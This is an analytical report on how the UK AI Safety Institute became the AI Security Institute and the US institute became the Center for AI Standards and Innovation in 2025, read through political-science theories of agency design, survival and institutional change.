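McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, asked how the politicians who create an agency can hold it to their bargain. Correcting the agency afterwards works badly. In an invented example, policy runs on a scale from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they agree on a law at 5. The agency then implements it at 7. The president prefers 7 to 5, so he vetoes any bill that would restore the bargain.

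Now suppose the agency moves policy to 10. All three want to correct this, but the president will reject anything below 6, because 6 and 10 are equally far from his preferred 8. The original 5 cannot be restored in either case.

McCubbins and colleagues made the argument in two dimensions and applied it to air pollution. Courts required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the air in clean areas from getting much worse, which the legislators who wrote the 1970 law had arguably not expected. The House, Senate and president could not agree on a substantial reversal. In 1977 Congress made the agency keep a fuller written record and state its reasons more clearly, which reduced the chance of further surprises.

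Founders who know what they want from an agency can write it into the law. If the subject is technical or changes quickly, they can instead decide whom the agency must hear. Rules on notice and evidence force the agency to reveal its plans while the coalition that created it can still act. These rules also favour the groups the founders meant to help, and those groups can complain to politicians when the agency departs from the founders' aims.

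AI changes quickly, but the founders of the two institutes used almost none of these devices. No law required either institute to consult anyone before it dropped a test. The American consortium included companies and civil society groups, and the TRAINS taskforce included the security agencies, but the administration could dissolve both. McCubbins and colleagues observed that presidents need procedural safeguards less than Congress does, because they can dismiss agency heads and issue orders alone. The next president would have the same powers.

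Moe offered another motive for restricting an agency in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). A coalition that fears losing the next election puts its agencies beyond political control, including its own. Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) noted that neither argument accounts for a new majority's ability to repeal the protections along with the policy. He answered that agencies insulated from the president stay closer to the views of the middle of Congress, which change more slowly than those of successive presidents. Congress then has less reason to close them. No measure of policy exists across hundreds of agencies, so Lewis assumed this closeness and tested only whether insulated agencies last longer.

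Agencies with these protections did last longer in his data, which cover agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The multiples in the table follow from his model's coefficients and compare the expected life of agencies with and without each protection, other things being equal.

| Presidential tool | Protection Congress can give | Expected life with the protection | US centre at the end of 2024 |
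|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that create, change or close a unit | Creation by statute | 1.6 times as long | No statute of its own |
| Reorganisation plans that took effect unless Congress objected | Exemption from such plans | 11.6 times, but only one exempt agency ever ended | Not applicable; the power lapsed in the 1980s |
| Budget review by the White House | Leave to bypass the review | 4.1 times | None |
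| Dismissal of agency heads | Fixed terms of office | 1.5 times, the weakest result statistically | None |
| Free choice of nominees | Limits on seats for one party | 3.2 times | None |

Regulators also lasted longer, but neither AI institute was one. Lewis put a regulator's chance of reaching fifty years at about 48 percent, compared with 25 percent for other agencies.

### How long agencies last

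Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this belief in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 175 agencies on the 1923 list (15 percent) had disappeared by 1973, and the 1973 list included 246 newer ones.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 of 426 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article gives 62 percent. His 2004 count, 250 of 423, is also 59 percent.

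Most of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's figures comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed many short-lived agencies, including any that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also counted only agencies inside executive departments. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) adds that many of his agencies performed core tasks of the state, and that Kaufman admitted a bias towards continuity. Lewis tracked agencies from birth and included many that presidents had created by order. Lewis's figure is therefore the better guide for a body founded by executive action in 2023.

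Neither figure measures how often governments abandon a task. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis did not count a name change alone as the death of an agency. Boin and colleagues went further and treated an agency as alive even if it changed both its name and some of its functions. A government could therefore rename an AI institute and take away its work on bias, and the institute would still count as a survivor in the statistics.

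From the same data, Lewis estimated that a president from the other party raised an agency's yearly risk of termination by about 67 percent, and that one-party control of the White House and Congress roughly doubled it. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. From January 2025 the US centre would face a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Multiplying the first two estimates puts its risk at about 3.3 times the level under President Biden, who had faced a Republican House since before the centre existed. This comparison is rough, because Lewis left out offices too small for the official government manual, and the centre had around a dozen staff.

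Presidents also close agencies their own party created. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Democrats abolished 83 percent of those that disappeared. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest. Relief bodies lasted about as long as those eight, so the emergency nature of the work may explain part of the difference.

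*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) gives a reason to expect that politicians would be slow to close the institutes. Politicians learn slowly whether an agency is loyal and competent because its visible failures are rare, and they have reason to wait because closing it is hard and almost impossible to reverse. In the paper's data, the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency's creation, an age the AI institutes would reach in late 2028. But the model describes politicians judging agencies they created, and a president who inherits an agency from an opponent may have already made up his mind.

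A particular line of work can endanger an agency. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had expanded into health care, which many Republicans thought lay outside its charter. Democrats overlooked this while they held the majority, but Republicans closed the office in 1995 after winning control of Congress. The most similar work at the AI institutes was the study of bias and misinformation.

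### The powers of a prime minister and a president

A British prime minister can create, merge or close departments largely at will. Rishi Sunak formed the UK institute's parent department this way in February 2023. A unit with no statutory basis is even easier to change. The limits on this power are the Treasury, cabinet colleagues and a permanent civil service whose members ministers do not choose.

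Structures protect so little in such a system that founders have to rely on other means. Lewis cites an argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell that founders deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the beneficiaries, so that a reversal becomes politically awkward. The UK institute's founders had done something similar by spending early on researchers and computing and using the Bletchley Park summit to tie Britain's standing abroad to the institute.

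*The Politics of Agency Death* (James et al., 2015) examined the survival of British executive agencies, which are units inside departments with their own management, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy press coverage. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. The UK institute was not an executive agency, but it had a Conservative founder, plenty of press coverage and no income of its own.

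An American president cannot change a statute or appropriate money without Congress. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also limits a president's power to withhold funds that Congress has approved. A stopgap law signed on 21 December 2024 kept most spending near existing levels until 14 March 2025, so a new budget could not reshape the US centre in the new president's first weeks. Congress had also given NIST, the centre's host, duties on AI standards that an executive order could not remove.

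But the president controls units that exist only through executive action. Trump would have about as much freedom to change the centre's name, head and mission as Starmer had with the UK institute. He would have less freedom to change NIST's statutory work and funding.

### Layering, drift, displacement and conversion

Survival statistics measure closure, but most political change stops short of it. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) classifies gradual change by whether opponents hold strong veto points (places in the political process where they can block a change) and by how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the institution's rules.

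| | Low discretion in applying the rules | High discretion in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto points** | *Layering*: reformers add new rules beside the old ones | *Drift*: the rules stay, but their effect changes as the world does |
| **Weak veto points** | *Displacement*: new rules replace the old ones | *Conversion*: people use the existing rules for new purposes |

A government that cannot cut a public pension may use layering, adding a private scheme beside it. The American minimum wage is an example of drift, because it loses real value when prices rise and Congress leaves the rate unchanged. Thelen's best-known example of conversion is German vocational training. An 1897 law strengthened craft associations partly to counter organised labour, but unions later helped to run the training system that grew from it.

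The UK institute had weak veto points because nobody outside the government could formally block a change of mission. Discretion was high because the founding paper set a broad mission. This combination places the institute in the cell for conversion.

The US centre's broad mandate also fits conversion, because a commerce secretary could tell the same testers to serve a different purpose. Two parts of its work fit less well. The October 2024 memorandum set particular tests and deadlines, which left little discretion, and a president could replace it by signing a new one. That points to displacement. The standards work had support in statute, so Congress could obstruct its removal, but NIST had wide discretion over how to carry it out. If that work changed against the wishes of Congress, drift would be the likelier form.

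Where veto points are weak, a leader could abolish an institute and start again, and Mahoney and Thelen's scheme does not fully explain why he would convert it instead. The costs that Carpenter and Lewis describe help explain this, since a new body would have to rebuild what the existing ones already had. The scheme also identifies only the form of change, so the new purpose has to come from the leaders' aims.

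### What the new leaders wanted

On balance, Labour's new ministers seemed to want a stronger institute with much the same scope. The party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In October his department had backed new research grants on deepfakes, misinformation and other risks to society. But economic growth was Labour's first priority, and in August it had shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource.

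The American evidence pointed to a sharper break. Trump's platform opposed the executive order behind the centre and tied AI policy to free speech, so work on bias and misinformation was an obvious target, unlike testing for weapons and hacking risks. The centre already had some Republican support in Congress, and the rivalry with China gave the new administration its own reasons to understand advanced models. Trump had also ordered NIST in 2019 to produce a plan on AI standards. His withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in his first term suggested he was unlikely to support a broad international network.

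How quickly a government can change an agency should depend on the tool it uses. A president can revoke an order on his first day and replace an unprotected agency head within weeks. Research that Lewis cites found that presidents took about two years to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. The US centre had no fixed terms, so its instructions should change within six months and most of its work within a year. Budget changes would take longer. Starmer's government had been in office for almost six months without renaming the UK institute or rewriting its mission. Major changes there should follow the promised legislation, in late 2025 at the earliest.

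This forecast differs most clearly from the organisational one over societal-impact work in Britain. Labour's stated aims implied that the institute would continue this work, while staff interests implied that it would narrow it. The British and American bodies should diverge soon after January 2025 if leaders decide, because their leaders wanted different things, but should change more slowly and in similar ways if staff and supporters decide.

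A defender of political control theory could explain away a failed prediction by saying that the leaders' aims had changed. That defence needs evidence of the new aims that dates from before the institutes' work changed. The predictions below are conditional on the leaders' aims staying as they were in December 2024.

| Function | UK institute | US centre | How soon | Observation that would count against it |
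|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Expanded to support binding rules | Kept, with national security as its stated purpose | US: new instructions within six months. UK: after legislation | The UK cuts its testers, or the US abandons tests for weapons and hacking |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Kept | Narrowed to risks with a clear security use | US: within a year | The UK closes its research, or the US centre keeps its full range under new leaders |
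| Safeguard testing | Kept or expanded | Kept for weapons and hacking; dropped for harassment and impersonation | US: within a year | The UK stops the tests, or the US keeps the wider list of harms |
| Societal-impact work | Kept | Dropped | US: within six months | The UK narrows it under the same government, or the US continues work on bias |
| Guidelines and standards | Expanded modestly to support legislation | Kept, without material on bias and misinformation | US: revised texts within a year. UK: after legislation | The US stops issuing guidance or leaves the old texts unchanged, or the UK gives the institute no new role after legislating |
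| Access to unreleased models | Expanded from promises to legal duties | Kept on a voluntary basis | US: agreements continue through 2025. UK: after legislation | The UK drops its plan for binding duties, or the US ends the agreements |
| Publication of results | Kept | Narrowed, with the White House deciding more of what comes out | US: within a year | The UK publishes much less, or the US publishes more without White House involvement |
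| International cooperation | Kept | Narrowed to a few allies | US: within six months | The UK withdraws from the network, or the US takes on a larger role in it |

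## The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute, February 2025

On 3 February 2025, British ministers were still promising Parliament a law to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February, before introducing that law, they renamed it the AI Security Institute.

### From the King's Speech to Munich

Labour was slow to turn its manifesto pledge of binding rules for AI developers into a bill. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's planned laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Euronews (2024) reported. According to the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), a ministerial statement of 26 July, the planned law would give the institute "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term", and a consultation would open shortly. In November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, promised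 the institute independence, which according to Tech Monitor meant making it an arm's-length body outside his department.

Meanwhile, the government had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for AI and economic growth, which it published in January 2025. Clifford recommended that the institute "maintain and expand" its research on evaluations, foundational safety and "societal resilience", and that the government enlarge its grants for research on systemic AI safety. In its formal reply of 13 January, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government accepted the recommendation on research and repeated its intention to make the institute a statutory body, but left the money to later spending reviews. On 3 February, in a statement on cyber security, *The Government response to the Call for Views*, Kyle (2025) again promised binding requirements for developers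 and a stronger role for the institute.

The AI Action Summit in Paris came a week later. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the UK and the US did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but objected that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry and nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

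On 13 February Axios (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Kyle confirmed the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, and his department issued a press release. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises his department.

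### The new remit beside the old one

The table compares the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, with Kyle's statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and his letter to Onwurah (2025). The founding paper of 2023 is the baseline.

| Function | Press release, 14 February | Statement and letter, 24 February | Compared with 2023 |
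|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; a new criminal misuse team | The same list and team | Wider: fraud and child sexual abuse are new |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | No mention | Both: risks "from the models themselves" | Still in view, with no programme named |
| Safeguard testing | No mention | No mention | No stated change |
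| Societal-impact work | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | The same; other departmental programmes to deal with bias | Narrower on bias and discrimination; unclear on the rest |
| Guidelines and standards | No mention | No role for the institute | No stated change |
| Access to unreleased models | Anthropic to keep working with the institute | Statement: tests in partnership with companies | Still voluntary |
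| Publication of results | Evidence to help policymakers | Statement: research to go to allies | Less emphasis on the public |
| International cooperation | Protection for allies' citizens as well as Britain's | Statement: shared research with allies | More emphasis on allies |

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government had announced earlier that month that it would outlaw AI tools optimised for this purpose. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that online reports of such material had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which thieves used live deepfake video to pose as bank officials and stole $25 million. Criminals do not need the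 most capable models for either offence, so the team took the institute some way from its original focus on those models. Kyle gave no headcount or budget for the team.

Some of the ties with defence and cyber agencies in the announcement may already have existed. In its press release, the department said the institute would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, but in his letter Kyle described the institute's scientists as already working closely with the laboratory. He also named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners. The founding paper had promised evaluations that drew on expertise inside government.

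Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Openly released models had been in scope since 2023, but the emphasis on a model's origin was new. It followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he mentioned in Munich. He said there that the government could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with allies, a weaker commitment to publication than the one in the founding paper.

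### Where the work on bias would go

The department wrote in the press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias and discrimination had been among the institute's evaluation priorities, but freedom of speech never had. Ministers did not mention privacy, psychological harm or manipulation, which had come under the same heading as bias in 2023. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks", which went further than anything ministers had said.

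Meyer had asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no reply by the time he published. Ten days later, Kyle wrote to Onwurah that his department was addressing these matters through "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and through its work on AI assurance. The challenge was a grant competition, opened in October 2023, for ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems. AI assurance means checking that a system works as its makers claim, and the department was already promoting it when the institute began.

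Both programmes were older than the decision they were supposed to make up for. Neither gave officials the job of testing frontier models for bias before release, which the institute had been well placed to do. Kyle's letter therefore does not show that this work had moved to another body. Whether the institute narrowed the work or dropped it depends on what its researchers did afterwards.

### Risks "from the models themselves"

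Kyle ended the letter with a paragraph on future dangers, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that without the "checks and balances" of human direction, risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but Britain was putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure, so "we cannot afford to ignore them". The founding paper called the risk from the models themselves "loss of control", a term Kyle did not use in the letter.

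The statement to Parliament has almost the same passage, followed by a sentence that is not in the letter: "The Security Institute will be critical to this mission." This gives the job to the institute, whereas in the letter Kyle committed only the government in general to paying attention. He had been blunter in Munich, where he said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

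The department left all of this out of the press release, and the omission affected how people first understood the change. Meyer's article appeared the evening before the speech, American time, and he wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared worrying only about misuse to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. This is a fair criticism of the press release, but not of the speech, the statement or the letter.

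Ministers gave no reason for leaving out loss of control. They may have done so only because the release was about crime and economic growth, and many readers would find the danger remote. Loss of control still falls within the AI Security Institute's mission, which it now describes as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That phrase covers accidents and misbehaving models as well as criminals.

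### "The work won't change"

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". The department was also ruling out work on bias, so the institute's work could stay the same only if it had not included bias. Kyle came close to saying this when he told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

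Hogarth's claim is wrong about the mandate. Societal impacts were one of the institute's four areas of evaluation in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had also suggested that the institute might develop techniques to analyse training data for bias and seek ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. The government had advertised the idea of analysing training data in its launch announcement. Meyer pointed out that the institute had since invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion and on bias in systems used by transport and emergency services.

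Hogarth's claim is better supported if he meant where most of the effort went. The institute's published pre-release tests from 2024 did not cover discrimination. The Center for Data Innovation agreed in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks". Its agreement is useful support because the Center, which favours faster adoption of AI, thought the renaming achieved little and had no reason to help the institute's case.

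So the exclusion took less away from the institute in practice than the 2023 paper would suggest, though it still removed work that the government had promised. A simpler objection to Kyle's claim is also that a new team studying fraud and child sexual abuse is a change in the work, whatever happened to the research on bias.

### The critics and the government's answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, objected most strongly to the exclusion. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him more fully. Birtwistle accepted that national security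 was an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but also wanted someone to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the Bengio report's finding that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. Kyle used the same report in Munich to raise the possibility of danger from the models themselves.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data AI companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide such questions alone.

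Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier models. She argued that such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating this, but warned that superficial tests could lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

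Kyle replied that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. In Munich he also argued that the institute's staff were scientists and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He has a point, because any test for bias needs a standard of fair treatment and people disagree about the standard. But measuring whether a model gives different advice to men and women is ordinary empirical work, and an institute can report the difference without ruling on whether it is unjust. Testers of weapons risks also rely on someone else to judge how much help to an attacker is too much.

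Kyle took nearly the opposite view to Khlaaf, who had demanded distance from industry. He told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit of the department had negotiated the agreement, but Anthropic was now both a possible supplier to the government and a developer whose models the institute tested.

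### Why the government did it

Many commentators thought Britain was following Washington, and Meyer wrote that it seemed to be falling into "lockstep" with President Trump. The timing supports them. Vance attacked "safety" in Paris, both Britain and the US refused to sign the declaration, and the new name came three days later. Ruling out work on "freedom of speech" also fits, since the institute had no programme on it and American Republicans cared about it a great deal.

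The delay of the AI bill provides related evidence. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) relayed a Guardian report in which unnamed Labour sources attributed the delay to a wish to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation had led to the delay. The department answered only that it was still refining its proposals and would consult in due course.

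Downing Street denied any American influence on the Paris decision. "This isn't about the US", a spokesman said, in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). One would expect a denial whether or not it was true, so two other facts are better evidence. A new team shared with the Home Office probably took longer than three days to arrange, so officials had very likely begun planning before Vance spoke, though perhaps with the new administration already in mind. Kyle also warned in Munich about losing control of AI, which would be odd if the speech was meant to please Vance. American preferences may well explain the vocabulary and the date, but they do not explain the whole remit.

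Economic growth appears throughout the announcement, starting with the title of the press release. But the wish for growth cannot explain the new name by itself, because Labour had it before the change too. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress", and he assured his Munich audience that the institute's tests were not "a barrier to market access". He argued that businesses adopt a technology only when they trust it. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already put the pledge of binding regulation in a chapter called *Kickstart economic growth*. In January 2025 the government accepted Clifford's growth plan, including more research on societal resilience, without changing the institute's name. The Center for Data Innovation thought that a government serious about adoption would have founded an "AI Solutions Institute" instead.

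Kyle's explanation, which he wrote to Onwurah, was that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He made a similar claim in Munich and cited no survey on either occasion. Birtwistle said the narrowing was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", and gave no figures in his statement either. Most people probably do expect a security institute to work on weapons and crime. That is a reason to match the work to the new name, but it does not show that anyone wanted the name changed.

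The remaining possibility is that ministers or the institute's leaders wanted to protect it by making its purpose easier to defend. The Center for AI Policy said some people had come to think that "AI safety" included emotional harm, which the center called a highly partisan issue. Few politicians of any party oppose tests for biological weapons or efforts to stop child abuse. The institute also faced a spending review. Sympathetic outsiders seemed ready to accept the new name if the work continued. *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, a press notice by MacKenzie, quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

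No minister gave this reason, but ministers would probably not have announced it even if it were true. This explanation fits the facts better than public expectation does, because it accounts for the removal of the most divisive subject, the survival of loss-of-control research and the insistence that nothing had changed. It is also compatible with a wish to please Washington, because a body that American officials did not dislike could more easily keep working with American companies.

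The public documents do not show who proposed the change. If Hogarth and his colleagues asked for it, the renaming looks like an agency giving up a troublesome task, as Wilson would have advised. If Kyle imposed it, it looks like political control of a kind that Labour's stated aims in 2024 gave little reason to expect, because he acted before any legislation and ruled out work his party had supported.

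In July 2025 the institute still had no basis in law, though a statute would have protected it more securely than a new name. Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, was still writing that month of an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would now have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

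## The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, January to June 2025

The US institute faced a threat to its existence before it was renamed. After Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, NIST appeared ready to dismiss most of the institute's staff. Trump's commerce secretary renamed the institute on 3 June.

### Two orders and two vacancies

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on which the institute was based, along with 77 other orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The list did not include the memorandum of October 2024, which had set the institute's tests and deadlines. But Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

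Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of it that conflicted with the new policy. He also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave his advisers, including David Sacks, 180 days to write an action plan.

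Neither order closed the institute, as Meyer (2025) noted of the revocation in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The Department of Commerce had set up the institute inside NIST, and both orders left agencies' statutory powers intact. The review could still have led to the institute's closure, because it was an obvious example of something an agency had done under Biden's order.

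Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on 5 February (Insurance Journal, 2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, so neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head while the new administration decided what to do with them. Kelly wrote on leaving that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. Its staff did not attend the Paris summit the following week because they had not been invited, Axios (2025) reported.

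### The dismissals that stopped short

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its workforce. All were on probation, which usually covers the first year or two of a federal job and makes a worker easy to dismiss. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Axios described it as already "gutted".

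Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously that some employees had received verbal notice that day, but officials had not decided how many would go, and the institute's staff "could also face cuts". It was also unclear whether anyone had targeted the institute because it worked on AI safety. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and the planned firings would also have cut more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip factories.

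On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the chip offices and that none were technical staff. The testers were therefore not among those dismissed, although the figure does not include anyone who had already resigned.

### The case for keeping the centre

Supporters had seen the danger in 2024 and tried to remove it by giving the institute a basis in law. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to do so. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

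In July 2024, fifty groups, including the Federation of American Scientists (2024), wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in support of a statute. The October 2024 letter from the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ITI and ARI, 2024) had more than 60 signers. Besides the companies already mentioned, they included Anthropic, Google, IBM, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, as well as universities and groups worried about catastrophic risk. Musk's company xAI did not sign. The signers argued that other countries were founding their own institutes, and that the US would either lead this work or "risk letting other countries write the rules". The House and Senate had to agree on a single text before that Congress ended in early January 2025, but did not.

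A statute might not have kept the word "safety" in the institute's name. In early February Obernolte, one of the institute's main Republican supporters, said he would reintroduce legislation to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Four months later the administration also kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name.

When the dismissals seemed certain, most of the public defence came from advocacy groups and former officials. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings "would be trivial", while the government would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Jim Secreto, who had worked for Biden's commerce secretary, argued that the new secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change the policy and keep the technical staff to carry it out.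 Another former Commerce official suggested that Lutnick needed the institute if he wanted "a seat at the table" on AI. This was probably the shrewdest argument, since it gave Lutnick a reason of his own to keep a body he had inherited.

Obernolte's office and the offices of four senators who had led the Senate's bipartisan work on AI all declined to comment to Axios.

### Why it survived

By late February the centre had no director and no statute or executive order supporting it, and NIST could dismiss most of its staff with little procedure. Lutnick could have closed it simply by announcing the closure. He did not explain publicly in June why he had kept it, so the reasons must be inferred from what he and others did beforehand.

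At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. He favoured a "light-touch model" with voluntary standards, like those NIST had written for cybersecurity, and wanted the rest of the world to follow American standards. He said this before the dismissals became an issue and before he had a department to defend, so his testimony is fairly good evidence of what he wanted. An AI testing body inside the standards agency was useful for promoting such standards, regardless of its name under Biden.

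The centre may also have survived partly because NIST dismissed 73 people instead of 497, a decision that had little to do with AI. Most of the threatened employees in NIST's other offices kept their jobs too. Elsewhere in the government, officials were dismissing people and then asking them to return once they understood what those people did.

Support from industry probably helped the institute survive, though there is less direct evidence for this. Leading AI companies had asked Congress to make the institute permanent, so an administration that wanted to please them had little to gain by closing it. Axios reported in May that both parties had considered its work important.

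### A change of vocabulary

The institute's partners encountered the president's language before the institute was renamed. WIRED reported in March that NIST had removed references to "AI safety" and fairness from its instructions to outside researchers. In April, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, confirmed that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. Partners who worked on fairness now had less reason to propose such projects, though the removal does not prove that anyone stopped one.

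Some conservatives already suspected the institute of policing speech. On 7 March, the conservative Christian legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed a freedom of information request for messages between the institute's staff and members of its consortium that contained the word "misinformation" (ADF, 2025). Lutnick's complaint about "censorship" three months later may reflect the same suspicion, although he gave no example.

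The institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the change was days away. One of its sources had seen an early draft of the announcement, in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Five days later, Lutnick announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

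### What Lutnick kept, added and left out

The table compares only the wording of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) with that of the late 2024 mandate.

| Function | Statement of 3 June 2025 | Compared with late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | The same fields |
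| Loss-of-control and alignment research | No mention, except of "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems | Tests of autonomy and of models that build other models are missing |
| Safeguard testing | Finding vulnerabilities; guidelines on the security of AI systems | Similar, in more general terms |
| Societal-impact work | No mention of bias, privacy or individual rights | Missing |
| Guidelines and standards | Guidelines and voluntary standards, written with other parts of NIST | Similar, with more stress on security |
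| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Still voluntary; no mention of access before release |
| Publication of results | No mention | A weak commitment is now missing |
| International cooperation | Opposition to foreign regulation; US "dominance" of international standards | No mention of allied institutes |

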